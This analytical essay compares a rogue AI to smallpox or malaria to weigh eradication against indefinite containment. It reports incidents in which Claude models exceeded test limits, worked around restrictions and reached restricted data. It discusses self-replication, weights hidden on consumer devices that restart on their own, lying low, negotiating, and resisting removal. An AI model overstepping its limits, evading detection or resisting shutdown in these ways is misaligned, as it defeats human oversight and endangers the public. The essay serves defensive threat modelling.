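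Avoiding discovery may be the easiest of these. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, and the two organisations it had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic could look back because it had kept records of what its models did, but nobody would have such records for a copy running on a stranger's computer.

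Tests with internet access deliberately switched on had worse results. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The review covered many models and exercises, so the two rates are not comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat the lower figure as a general rate.

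Unintended actions also happened in ordinary work. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data or exceeded the limits on its web access. Some cases involved websites of American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier breaches. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

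Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and regulators have begun to ask for more. In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the EU's AI rules. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report.

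People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission says it has only asked for information and is still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but the law exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during testing. A fine would fall on the developer, so it might lead companies to secure their tests better, but it could not stop a copy of the AI that was already running elsewhere.

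## Would a rogue AI be more like smallpox or malaria?

A rogue AI would resemble smallpox if it had only a few copies, could run only on rare hardware and was noticeable whenever it acted. It would resemble malaria if many copies lay dormant on ordinary machines and changed in response to attempts to remove them. The same AI could start out like smallpox and become more like malaria as it spread, so the best response could change during a single incident.

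Nobody seems to have compared a rogue AI with these two diseases in print, so what follows is mostly argument by analogy. The closest published discussion is *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* by the philosopher Maarten Boudry. He expects AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be very hard to stamp out. His reason comes from a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that any control measure that leaves survivors favours the copies best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

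### Can people find every copy in time?

A running copy of a large model should be easier to find than a person who carries malaria without symptoms, because of the hardware and power it uses. A dormant copy gives no such sign, and copying may also be hard to notice. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models instructed to copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable servers could do so, and that the large file transfers involved looked much like ordinary AI work.

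Finding copies eventually is not enough if new ones appear faster. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an epidemic model to rogue behaviour that spreads between AI agents. In the simplest model of this kind, each case leads to

R = *λ*/*γ*

others, where *λ* is the number of new cases that one case causes per day, and 1/*γ* is the average number of days before somebody isolates it or it recovers. Suppose that each copy of a rogue AI makes one new copy a day. If defenders take ten days to isolate a copy, which is about how long companies typically take to notice an intruder, R is 10. To bring R below 1, they would have to isolate each copy in less than a day. Smallpox teams had much more time, because about 16 days passed between one patient's fever and the next patient's.

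### Hidden stores and new outbreaks

A stored copy of an AI is like a vial of smallpox virus in a freezer if only a person can start it, and more like *P. vivax* in the liver if it can restart without help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that hides its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that restarts it once the authorities relax their measures. A search that found only running copies would miss the hidden copy.

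If the developer has published the weights, removing every copy is probably impossible, because many people will have lawfully downloaded them. The authorities could still shut down the copies that were acting outside human control, but the downloaded weights would remain permanently.

A rogue AI can also appear afresh. In the epidemic model, an agent that has had no contact with a rogue one can become rogue by itself, which the paper calls "accidental mutation". Suppose that this happens once in a million decisions. After a million decisions, the chance that it has happened at least once is

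1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Removing every rogue copy would therefore not be a permanent solution if the developer kept running the same model unchanged, because that model could go rogue again. Smallpox had no such source of new cases once the last chain of infection ended.

### Does one method work everywhere, and does it keep working?

Cutting the power stops a running copy on any machine, whatever its software. The method is as general as the smallpox vaccine in this respect, but somebody has to know where the machine is and be able to reach it. Deleting stored copies requires different work on different systems. One of Dowdle's conditions for an eradication programme is that its strategy must first succeed in a field test in a defined area. A hunter/killer AI could not meet this condition today because nobody has built one.

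Adaptation could make a good method fail, even if the copies do not plan anything. Suppose ten of 10,000 copies happen to differ in a way that hides them from a scan, and the scan removes 99 per cent of the others.

| Stage | Copies the scan can find | Copies it cannot find | Share it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| After the first scan | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After the survivors multiply a hundredfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
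| After the second scan | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The first scan removes almost 99 per cent of all copies and seems a great success. The second leaves ten times as many survivors as the first, and a third would achieve almost nothing. This can happen only if copies differ, pass on their differences and have time to multiply between scans. If all copies are identical, a method that works on one should work on all of them.

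Researchers disagree about how soon AI systems might evolve in this way. Boudry argues that AI is still domesticated, because people decide which models to keep and they prefer obedient ones. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that people can test a complex AI only by watching what it does, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They want regulators to act before the danger is obvious. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be banned, so the dispute is mainly about how close the danger is.

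A direct test would be more useful than either side's intuition. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess whether an AI deployment has become so capable of evolving that it needs special controls. In an emergency, the same assessment would help defenders judge whether a partial clean-up was likely to make the next one harder.

### Will every state cooperate, and can anyone prove the AI is gone?

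Gruetzemacher expects that a country could deal with a widely spread AI only if other countries cooperated or if it violated their sovereignty. Eradicating smallpox also required every country's cooperation, but no government wanted smallpox among its own people. A government might want to keep a capable AI to study it, to use it against rivals, or because it suspected that a rival had kept one. Two states that each kept a copy because they suspected the other had one would be in much the same position as the United States and Russia, which both hold smallpox virus, except that copying an AI takes no laboratory skill.

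Cooperation would be easier if the AI threatened every state equally and governments agreed on what was attacking them. It would be harder if removing the AI meant cutting off power or networks, because the country asked to do so would bear most of the damage while others shared the benefit.

Verifying that a rogue AI has been eradicated depends on whether a surviving copy would produce detectable signs. Two years without a case could reassure WHO's smallpox commissions because a surviving chain of infection would have produced patients. Suppose that, just after a clean-up, there is an even chance that some copy of the AI has survived.

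| Chance that a surviving copy shows itself in a year | Chance that a copy survives, after two silent years |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 47% |

Two years without any sign of the AI would be strong evidence that no copy survives if a surviving copy would almost certainly have acted by then, but almost no evidence if it would lie low. Gruetzemacher thinks a contained AI would probably not make itself known, and that people would be strongly tempted to restore the systems they had shut down. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he expects governments to do this only after a near-existential disaster.

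### Two cases and how to tell them apart

A rogue AI most resembles smallpox during what Gruetzemacher's framework calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a very capable system has just escaped, has not yet built up spare copies, and still depends on computers that people can identify. Suppose it has three running copies in two data centres, whose owners notice the extra load. Engineers can then carry out three tasks that each have a clear end: cut the power, secure the disks, and check a short list of machines that received large files from the data centres.

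The closest match to malaria is what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm of self-replicating agents, which occupy cloud services, consumer devices and other small machines. Each agent is modestly capable, but together they are hard to eradicate because they are so widespread and keep adapting. If many of them can also lie dormant, defenders face a problem similar to the one in Garki, a Nigerian district where a tenfold cut in transmission still left far more than enough for malaria to persist.

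In a real incident, investigators would have to find out which of these descriptions fits better.

| Question | Answer that points to smallpox | Answer that points to malaria |
|---|---|---|
| What does a copy need to run? | A cluster of scarce chips | A home computer or one common chip |
| Where have the weights gone? | To a short list of known machines | To unknown machines, or to the public |
| Do copies differ? | No | Yes, and the differences affect survival |
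| Can a dormant copy restart without human help? | No | Yes |
| Who owns the machines? | A few firms in cooperating states | Many people, some in hostile states |
| Would a surviving copy be noticed? | Within days or weeks | Perhaps never |

Some answers may suggest smallpox and others malaria. For example, a model that needs scarce chips may have left hundreds of stored copies. Defenders could then quickly end all the running copies and watch the places where a stored one could run. What a copy needs to run and where the weights have gone probably matter most, because they limit how many machines defenders have to search or watch.

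These answers can also change over time. Few servers connected to the internet have suitable chips today, but Air and colleagues point out that capable models are getting smaller and such chips are becoming more common. A stored copy of an escaped AI may be harmless this year because it can run only in a data centre, but it might later run on a home computer if engineers, or the AI itself, found a way to shrink such models.

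Gruetzemacher describes a worse case, in which a highly capable AI is already built into critical infrastructure and actively resists control. Neither smallpox nor malaria is a good model for this case, because such an AI could turn off a country's electricity in response to a campaign against it.

### Differences between an AI and a pathogen

Some mosquitoes avoid sprayed walls, but an AI might read the plans for its own removal. WHO lost nothing by publishing its methods and targets. Defenders against a capable AI would have to keep some plans secret and avoid using networks it might have entered. Ideally, they would also act everywhere at once. This favours a single well-prepared attempt over a series of clean-ups that each reveal the defenders' methods. Apparent success would also be less reassuring, because the AI could be hiding. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, a post that compares several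 fictional scenarios, concludes that an escaped AI might lie low to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. Fiction is weak evidence of what an AI would do, but hiding is an obvious option for any system that can plan.

An AI's ability to plan can also help the defenders. No threat could deter smallpox, but an AI that expects a strong response may decide not to attack. Gruetzemacher argues that well-protected infrastructure makes a takeover harder to plan and makes it more believable that governments would shut systems down. This deterrence could make indefinite containment safer, provided the AI can judge its chances and has something to lose.

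An AI can also negotiate. In one of the fictional scenarios, an escaped system contacts the American president with demands. A real one might offer to stop its attacks in return for computing power, or offer one government help against another. *You can't just unplug superintelligence* suggests that an AI could also persuade a curious hobbyist to run its code again after a shutdown. The longer copies exist, the more chances they have to persuade people, which is a reason to remove them. A truce could still give defenders time to prepare, but they would have no obvious way to check that the AI was keeping to it.

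The most important difference in people's favor is that an AI depends on hardware. Malaria's mosquitoes fed and bred without human help, whereas an AI needs chips, electricity and, if its copies are to work together, a network. Some measures against an AI also last longer. Insecticide sprayed on a wall wears off in months, but a repaired security hole stays closed, although new ones appear. Replacing vulnerable machines can lower R0 itself, much as draining marshes did for malaria. Better computer security and close tracking of advanced chips could therefore make removal possible in cases where it is impossible today.

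Finally, a contained AI may become more capable. The smallpox virus was no harder to stop in 1977 than in 1967, but a rogue AI might use ten years to find new weaknesses in software, acquire money or improve its own design. Defenders will have better AI too, and probably far more computing power. The rogue AI may fall further behind each year if it can get only a few chips, but if it can get many, waiting to eliminate it could be fatal.

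### How a small yearly risk adds up

Indefinite containment has to succeed every year. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent a year and each year is independent, the chance that containment lasts 70 years is

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49.

An arrangement that looks 99 per cent safe to each government in office is slightly more likely than not to fail within a lifetime.

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 70 years |
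|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 49% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 24% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 3% |

Whether containment is safer than removal depends on how long people expect to keep the AI contained. Suppose that an attempt at removal has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster and otherwise ends the danger. If containment carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, its total risk reaches 20 per cent after about 22 years. Containment would therefore be the safer choice over the next ten years but not over the next century.

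The risk may change over time. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year as defences improve, the chance of lasting 70 years is 82 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if the risk stays constant. If it grows by a twentieth each year, the chance is below 1 per cent. Whether defences improve or worsen relative to the AI therefore matters more than whether the risk in the first year is 1 or 2 per cent.

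These figures are based on the assumption that failure is final. When malaria control failed in Uganda, teams sprayed again and cases fell. If people could usually recapture an AI that broke out of containment, a 1 per cent yearly risk of a breakout would be much less alarming. The calculation is most relevant to an AI that could do irreversible harm the first time it got free.

### The case for indefinite containment

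Removing a rogue AI could do more harm than the AI itself. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down critical infrastructure could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and proposes that governments do so only when the AI's damage is on a similar scale. People already tolerate computer viruses rather than shut down infrastructure to remove them, and an AI that commits fraud and occupies stolen computers would not justify a blackout either, however long it continued.

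A failed attempt at removal can also leave defenders worse off. As in the example of the two scans, the copies that survive may be the hardest to find. Governments that have endured a costly shutdown for nothing may refuse to join another, just as the failure to eradicate malaria made donors wary of smallpox eradication.

Even a thorough shutdown may miss a few copies. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a participant in a Washington exercise describes how the players unplugged AI servers worldwide after an AI had openly gone rogue. This took a few months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also turned off the other AI systems that might have fought it, and at the end they largely agreed that they had lost. A game can't show what would really happen, because its designers decide what the AI is able to do. But it does illustrate a problem planners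 could easily overlook, that a general shutdown also removes AI systems the defenders could use.

Trying to remove a rogue AI might also provoke it to attack, even if it was otherwise doing little harm, because a system that expects people to delete it has less to lose. This is a good reason not to threaten removal before people can carry it out. It is a weaker reason never to attempt removal, because an AI that would attack to save itself might also attack later, when it was stronger.

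Boudry offers the most hopeful version of indefinite containment. He expects a lasting arms race in which helpful AI systems hunt rogue ones and neither side wins for good. He compares it to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. That record is evidence that people can live with harmful programs that copy themselves. But viruses do not plan, and most of the people who write them need a working internet and living victims. Boudry accepts that his argument would fail if one AI improved so fast that nobody had time to respond, though he considers this very implausible.

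### Containment as a stage before removal

Governments do not have to decide at the start whether to eliminate a rogue AI or contain it indefinitely. Gruetzemacher proposes stopping the AI from acting freely, then eliminating it, and only then relaxing the emergency measures. If governments relaxed them while copies survived, the danger would return to roughly its original level. Smallpox teams followed a similar order, containing each outbreak and then searching until no new cases appeared.

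Vermeer would use hunter/killer AI while the internet was still running. Gruetzemacher would use it mainly after containment, because such AI cannot cut off a rogue AI's power or communications quickly enough. Perhaps defenders could reconcile the two proposals by reconnecting one isolated section of the network at a time and searching it before moving on. Gruetzemacher also suggests that computers restart in a restricted "safe mode" until somebody has checked them.

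Whether to wait for better tools depends on how risky the wait is. Suppose that removal has a 50 per cent chance of success today, and would have a 90 per cent chance in five years. If containment fails in 1 per cent of years, the chance of getting through the wait and then succeeding is

0.99^5 × 0.9 ≈ 86 per cent,

so waiting is much better. If containment fails in 15 per cent of years, the result is 40 per cent, and an immediate attempt is better. The two options are equal at a yearly risk of about 11 per cent. This assumes that there is only one attempt and that a failed one is as bad as a failure of containment.

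If a rogue AI has three copies in two data centres, the chance of removing it is highest at the start and falls with every new copy, so containment should last only as long as it takes to secure the machines. If it has thousands of dormant copies, an immediate attempt would probably fail, and the wait for a better chance could last years. Governments could not leave power or networks off for that long, so they would need measures they could sustain, such as better security, control of advanced chips and constant searching.

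The malaria campaign shows how such a stage can become permanent. In 1969 the World Health Assembly called control a step towards eradication, but it set no test for when a country should attempt eradication, and money and attention moved elsewhere. A plan to contain a rogue AI before trying to remove it would need to state in advance what would trigger the attempt, such as a complete list of machines, a removal tool that had worked on an isolated network, or signs that the AI was becoming harder to contain. It would also need a budget that continued through years with no sign of the AI, because the AI could be hidden rather than gone.
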